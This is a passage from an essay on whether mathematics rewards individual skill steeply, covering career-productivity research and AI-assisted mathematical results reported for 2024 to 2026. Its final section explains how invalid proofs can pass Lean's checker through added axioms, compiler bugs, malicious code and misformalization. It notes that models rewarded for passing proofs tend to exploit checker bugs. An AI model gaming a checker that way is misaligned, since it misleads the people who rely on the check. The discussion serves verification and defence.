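Shockley thought these factors multiply. Someone who can't recognize a worthwhile result won't publish much, however well they write. If one scientist is 50% better than another on all eight factors, the first produces 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6 times as much. If the factors multiply, the logarithm of output, log Y, is a sum of eight terms. A sum of many independent terms tends to follow a bell curve, so a toy model can reasonably use one for log Y.

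Being slightly cleverer vastly increases a person's output only if it improves all eight of Shockley's factors. If it improves three of them by 50%, output rises to 3.4 times its original level. If it improves one by 50%, output rises by 50%. Several of the factors sound more like stubbornness than intelligence. The factors can also vary independently, in which case very few people will be well above average on all of them. Those few will dominate the publication counts even if each factor has only a modest effect on its own.

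The eight factors apply to any science. Easy checking would plausibly help most with the third, since a mathematician can use Lean to find out whether a proof works without having good judgment about it. Differences between scientists on that factor would then matter less, much as step-by-step checking reduces the reward for being careful.

### Luck and cumulative advantage

Success can also produce more success. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton called this the Matthew effect, after a line in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. Suppose two equally able mathematicians have one paper each. Papers lead to better jobs and more time for research, so suppose also that each mathematician's chance of writing the next paper equals their share of the papers so far. In the long run, every split between them is equally likely. Half the time, one ends up with more than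 three times as many papers as the other.

Agarwal and Gaule tested a small version of this. Olympiad medals depend on exact cutoffs, so in 2000 a contestant with 30 points got a gold medal and one with 29 got silver. Two such people are almost equally good, but one has a better line on their CV. If prestige drove later success, contestants just above a cutoff should do noticeably better than those just below. They didn't. A better medal raised the estimated chance of a PhD by only 1.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.5. The estimate for citations was close to zero, but uncertain enough to allow an effect of about 20% in either direction. (Just reaching the bronze medal even seemed to lower the chance of a PhD by 11 points, which is probably a fluke.)

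This is decent evidence that the olympiad results aren't mostly due to the prestige of medals. We can infer less from it about larger advantages. The students in Waldinger's study did much better if their department kept its best professors, which was a matter of luck for the students.

Sinatra and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact*, tried to separate luck from ability over whole careers. They found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. People often produce their best work fairly young, but on this account that is because they publish more papers when they are young. Their model gives each paper an impact of

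c = Q · p

where p is the luck of that paper, drawn from the same distribution for everyone, and Q belongs to the scientist. With equally lucky papers, a scientist with Q = 4 gets twice as many citations as one with Q = 2. A scientist who writes more papers also gets more draws of p, and so has a better chance of one enormous success.

Q was fairly stable throughout a career. This counts against a strong Matthew effect, because if fame steadily attracted more citations, Q should rise as scientists become famous. But Sinatra and colleagues calculated Q from citations, so it isn't an independent measure of ability. A lasting advantage from the start of a career, such as a famous adviser, would raise Q just as talent would. Sinatra and colleagues also developed their model mainly on physicists. It supports the idea that some scientists are persistently better than others, or at least better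 cited, but it gives no reason to think this is more true of mathematics than of other fields.

### Credit for finishing first

Mathematicians, like other scientists, give most of the credit for a result to whoever finds it first. Suppose that one mathematician would prove a theorem in 10 months and another in 11. The faster one gets the theorem named after her, and the slower one may get nothing. Her record is then far better than his, even though the world has the theorem only one month sooner than it would have without her.

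Easy checking probably makes this worse. When mathematicians can agree on whether a proof is complete, they can also agree on who completed it first, and the runner-up gets little credit. Two historians who write about the same war can both publish, because neither has finished the subject. So easy checking could make the rewards for skill in mathematics steeper while hardly changing how much mathematics gets done.

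In 2002 and 2003, Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, after working on it largely alone for years. He used a method that Richard Hamilton had spent two decades developing, and he turned down a $1 million prize for the proof partly because he thought Hamilton's contribution was no smaller than his own. Several groups of specialists spent about three years checking the proof.

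### The burden of knowledge

A mathematician has to learn a great deal before proving anything new, and the amount grows as results accumulate. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. He found that inventors were becoming older at their first invention, more specialized, and more likely to work in teams. *The Burden of Knowledge in Mathematics* (Brendel and Schweitzer, 2019) reported similar signs among mathematicians, including a rising age at first publication in leading journals.

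The Soviet collapse offered another way to test this idea, because it suddenly gave Western mathematicians much more to learn. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2016), in *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry*, found that team sizes then grew most in the subjects where Soviet mathematicians had been strongest, as one would expect if there was now too much for one person to know.

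Returns to skill could become steeper as the amount people must learn before doing new work grows. Suppose that a career lasts 40 years, including study, and that an ordinary learner needs 20 of them before she can produce new results. Someone who learns 25% faster needs 16 years, and has 24 productive years instead of 20. If knowledge grows until the ordinary learner needs 35 years, the fast learner needs 28, and has 12 productive years instead of 5. The fast learner's advantage rises from 20% to 140%, although both now achieve less than before.

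These numbers are exaggerated, and teams can reduce the burden by dividing up what each member has to know. But the example shows that returns can get steeper because results accumulate, even if they don't get any easier to check. In mathematics, results both accumulate and are easy to check, so we can't tell which matters more by studying mathematics alone.

### Comparisons with other fields

*The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) is the broadest comparison of output. It covers 198 samples totalling 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. In nearly all the samples, a small number of people accounted for a large share of the total output. Athletes get clear results quickly, while nobody can check whether a film performance was really the best of the year, yet entertainers and politicians showed the same pattern as everyone else. This suggests that easy checking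 isn't the only thing that lets a few people get so far ahead.

This is a good reply to the argument that mathematicians' lopsided output proves that checking matters. It is weaker against the claim about returns to skill, because O'Boyle and Aguinis had no separate measure of ability. Some of the unevenness also comes from what they counted. As Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) argued in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, counts of rare successes tend to be lopsided however the underlying performance is distributed. Most actors are never nominated for a major award, so most score zero, including many who are almost as good as the nominees.

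Mathematicians work in smaller teams than laboratory scientists. *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007) found that the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 in science and engineering over about 45 years, but only from 1.22 to 1.84 in mathematics. One person's ability therefore affects a mathematics paper more directly, while a brilliant chemist may have to wait for a colleague or a machine. That could make the returns to individual ability steeper in mathematics, but the reason would be that mathematicians need so little help and equipment. On the other hand, a very able head of a laboratory can improve the work of dozens of people.

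The closest thing to a direct comparison between mathematics and the life sciences is the effect of losing a leading figure, and it shows no clear difference. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) found that when an eminent life scientist died unexpectedly, their co-authors' output fell by 5% to 8% and didn't recover. In later work, Azoulay and others found that outsiders then published more in the dead scientist's subject. Both results resemble what happened in mathematics, where co-authors mattered to professors in Germany and the arrival of Soviet stars crowded out Americans in the same subjects.

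Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the effect of losing scientists with the effect of losing buildings to wartime bombing. Losing 10% of a department's scientists caused a lasting drop in output of 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its buildings reduced output temporarily, by 0.05 standard deviations. This suggests that scientists were harder to replace than buildings. These figures are averages across the sciences he studied. The difference would be less surprising in mathematics alone, which hardly needs buildings.

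One piece of evidence points the other way. Agarwal and Gaule mention research in Finland that found only a fairly weak link between scores on an army intelligence test and becoming an inventor. This link can't be compared directly with the one in mathematics, because the test measured only one kind of reasoning, in ordinary recruits, and becoming an inventor is a different kind of outcome from publishing mathematics. Flatter returns to skill among inventors would still be unsurprising, since inventors face costs, customers and rivals that mathematicians don't.

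### Data that would settle the question

The missing study would measure everyone's ability in the same way before they chose a career, then follow them into different fields. Armies that test most young men already have suitable records. A researcher could link the scores to later work in mathematics, chemistry, economics and history, and estimate how steeply achievement rises with ability in each field. Some recruits would need to take the test twice to show how much of a score is luck. Specialists could judge the work decades later without knowing who did it, since paper counts depend on how often people publish and citations depend partly on fame.

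If easy checking causes steep returns to skill, the returns should be steepest in the most checkable fields, even among fields with similar team sizes and similar amounts to learn. If checking isn't the cause, returns might be as steep in history as in mathematics.

An easier version of this comparison could use the olympiad contestants. Nearly four in five of them never got a PhD in mathematics, and many went into other sciences or industry. Agarwal and Gaule have made their replication data public, but their measures of research output cover only mathematics. Someone could find out what the other contestants achieved and whether an extra ten points predicted as much additional success for biologists as for mathematicians. The comparison would somewhat favor mathematics, because the olympiad tests mathematical talent, so its scores should predict success in mathematics best even if returns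 to general ability are the same in every field.

Measuring how much the world gains from a particular mathematician is harder, because it requires knowing what would have happened without her. Unexpected deaths and dismissals provide some evidence, but a study would have to follow the problems as well as the people. Little was lost if someone else proves a dead mathematician's next theorem within a year, but if it is still open 30 years later, her contribution was probably as exceptional as her publication record suggested.

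## What AI systems achieved in mathematics from 2024 to late 2026

It takes decades to see how much ability matters in a mathematician's career, but AI companies release stronger models every few months. In the summer of 2024, the best systems could solve most of the problems on a school olympiad paper. By November 2026, one had helped to prove the Riemann Hypothesis. The companies announced nearly all of these results themselves, and for several they haven't disclosed how much computing power or human help was involved.

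### Olympiads and FrontierMath

In 2024 AlphaProof and its companion geometry program scored 28 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where human contestants between 1981 and 2000 averaged 16. A year later, Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model both scored 35, enough for a gold medal, with proofs in ordinary language instead of Lean. According to The Indian Express' *When machines do math*, the olympiad's own coordinators graded Google's proofs, while three former medalists graded OpenAI's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, as the contestants did, and could not use the internet or run code.

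In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and other models reportedly scored the maximum 42 points. The scores come from the companies or from outside testers, and no olympiad coordinator has certified them. A perfect score also gives only a lower limit on a model's ability.

Models then came close to a perfect score on a much harder test, Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath, which consists of research-level problems with answers that a program can check. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The problems changed between the two scores, because Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the original 50 in this tier with a corrected 43. But even if every error had made a problem impossible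 to get right, a perfect solver would have scored 58% on the old version.

### Open problems, October 2025 to August 2026

All those problems had known answers. An early claim about unsolved ones was wrong. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of them. As The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed.

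As late as January 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt judged that the models could solve problems of about contest difficulty. In February, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to try ten research-level questions with AI. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that answers to such questions were hard to verify without expert review.

AI solved its first major open problem in mathematics in May 2026. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A suitably scaled grid gives slightly more, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement gives many more than that. Formally, the maximum would be n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. On May 20, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had found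 arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. The factor n^0.014 is only about 1.2 for a million points, but it grows without limit, and any fixed δ above zero refutes the conjecture.

OpenAI had been testing this general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems. The model used known tools from algebraic number theory that hardly anyone had expected to help with a problem about points in a plane. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggests in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that people had made little progress partly because they believed the conjecture was true.

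More announcements followed in July, mostly on social media. The blogger Alberto (2026) reports that someone told GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, to spend at least eight hours on the cycle double cover conjecture, a 50-year-old problem about networks, and that it returned a proof after one hour. Later that month, people used AI to disprove the 30-year-old Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture and the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture.

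The most famous of the July results was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture is about maps with polynomial formulas, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map undoes the first one. The example above has determinant 1, and the map from (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes the example. Alpöge announced on July 20 that Claude Fable 5 had found a polynomial map whose determinant is a nonzero constant but which no polynomial map undoes.

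A computer can check a counterexample to this conjecture almost at once, by calculating the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place and so has no inverse. Yet nobody had found such a map in 87 years. Alberto quotes Terence Tao's view that Claude was "highly unlikely" to have found it by brute force.

Many of the year's results refuted something that most experts believed. A mathematician who spends five years trying to disprove a conjecture that turns out to be true may have nothing to show for it. An AI company can try to both prove and disprove hundreds of conjectures and report the ones it settles.

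On August 1, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an early version of Astra. One result, a proof that non-sofic groups exist, settled a central question in the study of symmetry. The tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that OpenAI didn't disclose how many other problems it had tried without success. OpenAI's Noam Brown did mention "other major problems" that Astra had failed to solve.

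Later in August, Anthropic announced its own result, on the Riemann Hypothesis. The Riemann zeta function has infinitely many zeros that carry information about the prime numbers, and the hypothesis states that all of them lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of the zeros. According to Anthropic, an unreleased version of Claude proved it for at least 67.2%.

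Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked Claude to try to prove the hypothesis itself. Claude generated 650 ideas, and all of them failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. The copies ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's arguments, while Sumner mostly sent messages like "keep going". The successful argument combined results from several earlier papers.

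Even a bound of 100% wouldn't have proved the hypothesis, because infinitely many exceptions can make up 0% of an infinite set. For example, there are infinitely many perfect squares, but their share of the whole numbers up to n shrinks to zero as n grows. Anthropic didn't expect these techniques to lead to a proof.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves:

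∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity of the fluid, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity, or internal friction, and f is any outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without bound in a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each.

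The institute's official description allows four answers. Versions A and B claim that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. Versions C and D claim that some smooth flow breaks down under some smooth force. (A and C are about infinite space, B and D about a space that repeats itself.)

Diego Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had already found a promising way to prove a breakdown. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they combined infinitely many layers, each a smooth flow with a smooth force, to produce a singularity. By 2023 this worked for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. But the combined force wasn't smooth, so the method couldn't yet satisfy the Clay conditions.

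About a year before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University began working with Alpöge to remove that obstacle, using language models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Progress was slow until August 15, 2026, when they obtained a breakdown of the Euler equations with a smooth force. A week later, they had a Lean-verified proof.

OpenAI started much later and moved much faster. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives this account:

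1. On September 1, OpenAI researchers heard a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set a new internal model to work on all the open ones, with many copies, or agents, cooperating in groups. They gave versions A and B of Navier–Stokes to some groups and C and D to others.
2. They also tried easier problems. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations without an outside force, and found a singularity.
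3. The researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result.
4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, collected the most useful ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and passed them between groups. They also switched to a better-trained version of the model when it became available.
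5. On September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of around 10,000 agents arrived at a proof of version C, and of D as well. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put it into Lean and verify it.

The solution is a vortex that spirals inward, becoming longer and thinner as it speeds up. Its speed grows without bound, but its energy stays finite.

The agents produced about 130 billion tokens and 2.7 million messages on Navier–Stokes alone. If all 10,000 had worked for the full 88 hours, their total would have been 880,000 hours, the same as 440 people working for a year. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, put the cost at several million dollars. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price for Astra. At that price, the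 tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million.

Some mathematicians may feel that OpenAI solved the wrong version of the problem. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* explains that most experts leave out the force f because they assumed it didn't affect whether a breakdown is possible. OpenAI's proof depends on the force, and it isn't clear that the method can work without it.

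### The credit dispute

Buckmaster and Alpöge released their results just before midnight on September 7, hours before OpenAI's announcement. In a statement that Scientific American reported, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had concentrated on forcing, the approach that uses f, only after hearing about the pair's work. They had used Codex throughout, and he wrote that OpenAI wouldn't tell him whether it had trained the model on user data that might have included their sessions. He also alleged that OpenAI had offered him sole authorship of a paper on Navier–Stokes that would credit its model, and that Bubeck wanted to exclude Alpöge, who works for a competitor.

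OpenAI denied the allegations. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and that nobody looked up their data. It considers anonymized data from their use of its products unlikely to have helped improve the model, but can't rule it out. It says it offered to show them all its prompts, and it acknowledges that they were first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force. Quanta Magazine found that the people involved gave conflicting accounts of the conversations. Both teams owed a great deal to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whom Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official problem description, called the heroes of the story.

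Even by OpenAI's account, a rumor affected the outcome. Spending millions of dollars on a famous problem makes more sense if someone else appears to have just solved it. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumor that a program has a flaw can be enough for others to find it. This rumor was inaccurate, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a related problem, not a Millennium Prize problem.

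### OpenAI's October results

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gives 719, because OpenAI withdrew three the next day, while Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version at the time.

The claims include a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, another manuscript claims that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. Under the Riemann Hypothesis, every nontrivial zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The real parts of the zeros determine how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes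 below x. The error is at most around x^(7/8) if the 7/8 result holds, and around x^(1/2) under the full hypothesis. For a 25-digit x, those limits are about 10²¹ and 10¹².

The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt, and that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists the zeta result among the exceptions to the standard procedure and reports that a person edited it for readability.

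On October 26, OpenAI announced three larger results. One was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which is about how waves become smoother when averaged over time. If the proof is correct, it also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The Kakeya conjecture is that a set containing a needle pointing in every direction must have the same dimension as the space around it, even if the set has zero volume. Mathematicians had proved this in up to three dimensions.

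OpenAI also claimed to have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how much harder it is to find a solution than to check one. A logical formula with n true-or-false variables has 2ⁿ possible combinations of values, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰ when n is 100. Checking whether a given combination makes the formula true is quick. Some methods of finding one that does are faster than trying every combination, but according to the hypothesis, the time needed in the worst case for a standard class of formulas still grows like 2^(δn), for some fixed δ above zero.

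Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026) reports that the model found the refutation on October 16 and that a Lean version was ready a day later. Two of the mathematicians who proposed the hypothesis are among the reviewers. A refutation wouldn't make these problems easy, because an algorithm whose running time grows like 2^(n/log n) would refute the hypothesis and still be too slow for large n. The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* reports OpenAI's caution that practical improvements would need much more research. The result would still mean that, for a large class of problems, the gap between checking a solution and finding one is smaller than most computer scientists had assumed.

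The remaining claim is that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei, exists in a mathematically rigorous sense. Proving this is part of another Millennium problem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a committee of five physicists is keeping the 1,147-page proof private until they are convinced it is correct. Until they publish it, outsiders have little reason to count it as an achievement.

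### The Riemann Hypothesis

Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on November 20, along with a stronger Navier–Stokes result that he and Buckmaster had found. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean code, with a four-page note and no ordinary paper. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later, Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed a joint statement certifying both the formal statement of the hypothesis and the proof.

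The note includes a timeline of the work in October and November. Alpöge says he steered the research toward a promising approach, but Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". According to International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), he credits Claude with choosing the length of a long chain of constructions in the proof, and admits he hasn't mastered some of the mathematics the proof uses. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis, which concerns a wider family of functions.

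Alessandro Maria Masullo may also have proved the theorem, without AI. He had shared a 900-page draft with other mathematicians months earlier, and Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced the draft hours after Alpöge's proof appeared. Mathematicians are still reviewing it. If the draft is correct, people would soon have had a proof without Claude, and AI made much less difference than the announcement of Alpöge's proof suggests.

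### How far checking explains the gains

As far as the companies have described their methods, Lean played little part in finding most of these proofs. The 2025 olympiad models had no tools. In the August release, the translation into Lean came after the arguments were complete, and for Navier–Stokes a different model did the translation. Lean matters more for the Riemann proof, because outsiders have been able to check that proof only in Lean.

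Formal proof is only one kind of checking, though. Claude could quickly discard 650 failed ideas about the zeta function because it could check them by reasoning and calculation, whereas a chemist with 650 ideas for a catalyst might need to run 650 experiments. The companies also train their models with reinforcement learning, and have published little about how they reward proofs in ordinary language. So checking may have mattered a great deal during training, even where Lean was not important.

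Between 2024 and 2026, the models changed, as did the money spent on running them and the way people used them. Ease of checking can't explain the timing, because a mathematical proof was as easy to check in 2024 as in 2026. The problems that are still open are also about as checkable as those that have been solved.

| Result | Computing power reported | Human part reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten results, August 1 | About $2,000 of tokens in total | Preparing manuscripts with the model |
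| Zeta zeros, August | 31 million output tokens | Choosing the task and encouraging the model |
| Navier–Stokes, September 8 | 130 billion output tokens | Moving agents, supplying a related result and sharing ideas between groups |
| Most October 6 results | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking each | One prompt |
| Riemann Hypothesis, November 20 | Not reported | Steering toward an approach |

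Navier–Stokes took about 4,000 times as many tokens as the zeta result. The hundreds of October results each took far less computing power, so solving an open problem doesn't always require a huge budget, though the hardest ones may. Astra had failed on several major problems by August. A month later a stronger model solved Navier–Stokes, but it had an enormous budget and several hints from its users. To find out whether the model, the budget or the hints mattered, someone would have to give Astra the same budget and prompts.

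The existing literature was important in almost every case mathematicians have been able to examine. The zeta result combined published techniques, and the Navier–Stokes proof drew on the approach of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Bubeck said of the unit distance proof that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Models can read far more widely than any mathematician, and old theorems are unusually safe to build on because they remain true. This advantage is separate from easy checking, since a field with less reliable old results would reward wide reading less even if new results could be checked perfectly.

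The amount of expert direction varied the most. Sumner supplied almost no mathematics, whereas Alpöge is a professional number theorist, and his name is on the Jacobian counterexample, the Euler result and the Riemann proof. This might be because a good mathematician gets much more out of the same model, or because working at Anthropic gives him early access to better models, which few other mathematicians have.

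### Problems that AI didn't solve

Announcements of solved problems make the models look more reliable than they are. In a fixed-budget run by Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 open Erdős problems, about 3%. If each of the 372 families in OpenAI's October release came from a different problem, the company published results for about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems it had posed.

These percentages don't establish that the October model was better. With only 68 problems, a true success rate anywhere from 0.4% to 10% could plausibly have produced two successes. OpenAI also left out results that it considered less significant, and some that it published may be wrong. Open problems differ enormously in difficulty, and some have stayed open mainly because few people tried them.

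A low success rate can still produce a great deal of progress. Mathematicians would be delighted with a colleague who solved one in eleven of the open problems they suggested, if each attempt took an afternoon. But someone who needs the answer to one particular problem can't substitute an easier one, and the models of late 2026 would probably fail to solve the one they need.

The models may also have improved less than the speed of the change suggests. As in the earlier example of solvers with 5,000 attempts each, a better chance per attempt can turn likely failure into almost certain success. The models could therefore solve many open problems within a few months, without a sudden leap in ability, if the problems were about equally hard for them.

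### Forecasts made beforehand

Most of the recorded forecasts were too cautious. The Decoder reports that in 2025 prediction markets gave AI less than a 20% chance of winning olympiad gold by the end of the year, under slightly stricter criteria than OpenAI met. That June, Tao thought olympiad problems were too hard for AI to solve in real time. Understanding AI reports that he later speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis might come in 2050. It also reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

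One surprise is weak evidence against a forecaster, because events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. If the markets and the superforecasters had both been right about the odds, and the two events were independent, the chance of both happening would have been about 2%. This calculation is a little unfair to the forecasters, because people are more likely to cite forecasts that turned out badly. But the forecasters would need many forgotten successes to look well calibrated about AI and mathematics.

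Epoch AI's forecast that AI would probably surpass every human mathematician by the end of 2027 now looks more plausible than it did. But the forecast was about settling arbitrary mathematical statements, and a model that solves 2 problems out of 68 is still far from being able to do that.

Tao's date may have been wrong because he underestimated AI, or because he overestimated how hard the problem was. If Masullo's draft is correct, it would be evidence for the second, since it would mean a person could find a proof in 2026 with existing mathematics. In March, Tao had told Dwarkesh Patel that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. It isn't yet clear whether Alpöge's proof contains either.

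## What a checked proof does not establish

Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from the axioms, but it can't determine whether Alpöge's proof contains new mathematics. Even when Lean accepts a proof, people have to rule out several ways an invalid proof can appear to pass.

### Ways around the kernel

The easiest way to get an unproved theorem past a proof checker is to add an axiom. Adding one can be legitimate, as when an author openly assumes an earlier result that is too long to formalize. But Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, estimates that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

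Another way is to avoid the kernel. The command "native_decide" settles a question by running compiled code instead of building a proof step by step. This is faster, but the reader also has to trust Lean's compiler. Lean users have repeatedly exploited compiler bugs to prove False, a statement from which everything else follows. When the company Harmonic used native_decide in its 2025 olympiad proofs, Kim Morrison had to review the uses by hand, and concluded that they were fine.

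Lean is also a general-purpose programming language, so a file can run code while Lean is checking it. *Verifying leangoppa* (cr.yp.to, 2023) warns that malicious code in a project could spoil the verification or destroy files. In the same year, Jannis Limperg wrote a proof of False that the "#print axioms" command didn't detect. The kernel has also had bugs. Mario Carneiro found a serious one in May 2025, and the developers fixed it.

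A proof can rely on a bug in the checker without anyone intending it. Some of the proofs in the 2025 paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI system that writes Lean, relied on a bug in an old version of Lean. When a certain search command failed, Lean sometimes filled the gap with `sorry`, its placeholder for a missing proof, without warning. Listing the axioms each proof used would have revealed the problem. A model rewarded whenever a proof passes will tend to find bugs like this, just as other models learn to exploit a weak judge.

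Tools such as Comparator, from Lean FRO, guard against most of these tricks. Someone trustworthy first writes a "challenge file" containing the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. Comparator then checks whether a submission proves exactly that theorem.

### A formal statement that says too little

The challenge file can still be wrong, because its formal statement may not match the intended one. In the discussion that Rute started, Boris Alexeev calls this error, known as misformalization, the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat.

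Sometimes it is easy to see that a checked proof does not establish what was claimed. González (2025), in *MENTA v6*, announced a formal result about the Riemann Hypothesis, "verified without sorry". Rothgang replied by pointing to a line that González's own comment labeled a stub, or placeholder, of the zeta function, and a theorem about a placeholder does not establish anything about the zeta function itself.

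Other cases are subtler. The following code simplifies an example from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026). Suppose a textbook defines n₀ as the smallest natural number that isn't the sum of two natural numbers, defines r as 1/(n₀ + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

```lean
import Mathlib

noncomputable def n₀ : ℕ := sInf {n : ℕ | ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n}
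noncomputable def r : ℚ := 1 / (n₀ + 1)

theorem expand : (r + 1) ^ 2 = r ^ 2 + 2 * r + 1 := by ring
```

The natural numbers include 0 here, so every n is a sum of two of them, namely n + 0. Therefore n₀ doesn't exist, and neither does r. But sInf, which picks the smallest member of a set, returns 0 when the set is empty. In Lean, n₀ is 0, r is 1, and the theorem becomes 4 = 4. This is true, but it leaves out the textbook's assumption that n₀ exists.

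This would matter much more if the textbook's theorem were that n₀ is less than 100. The formal statement "n₀ < 100" is easy to prove, because the formal n₀ is 0. Anyone who trusted the translation would believe that a number with the required property exists when none does. A careful translator would instead write that there is an n below 100 with that property, which has no valid proof.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI could always tell whether a definition like this refers to anything, even if it could solve the halting problem (working out whether any given program will ever stop). A translator could still avoid this particular mistake by demanding a proof that the number exists and declining to translate without one. It would sometimes reject a good textbook, but the theorem doesn't rule out translating most real ones faithfully.

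Current systems aren't that careful. In the spring of 2026, Meta claimed to have used AI to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checks for faithfulness. According to Meta, the translation covered 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy looked through the translations and couldn't find one without a fatal error. Another reader found that the successful parts of an algebraic geometry book were exactly the parts already in Mathlib.

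In Rute's discussion, Timothy Chow points out that many experts can examine the single statement of a famous conjecture, but an ordinary referee would struggle to confirm that the Lean version of some lemma in a preprint means the same as the original. So a formal statement's faithfulness is easiest to establish for the problems that attract the most attention, and harder for the hundreds of specialized results in OpenAI's October release.

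### The check of the Riemann proof

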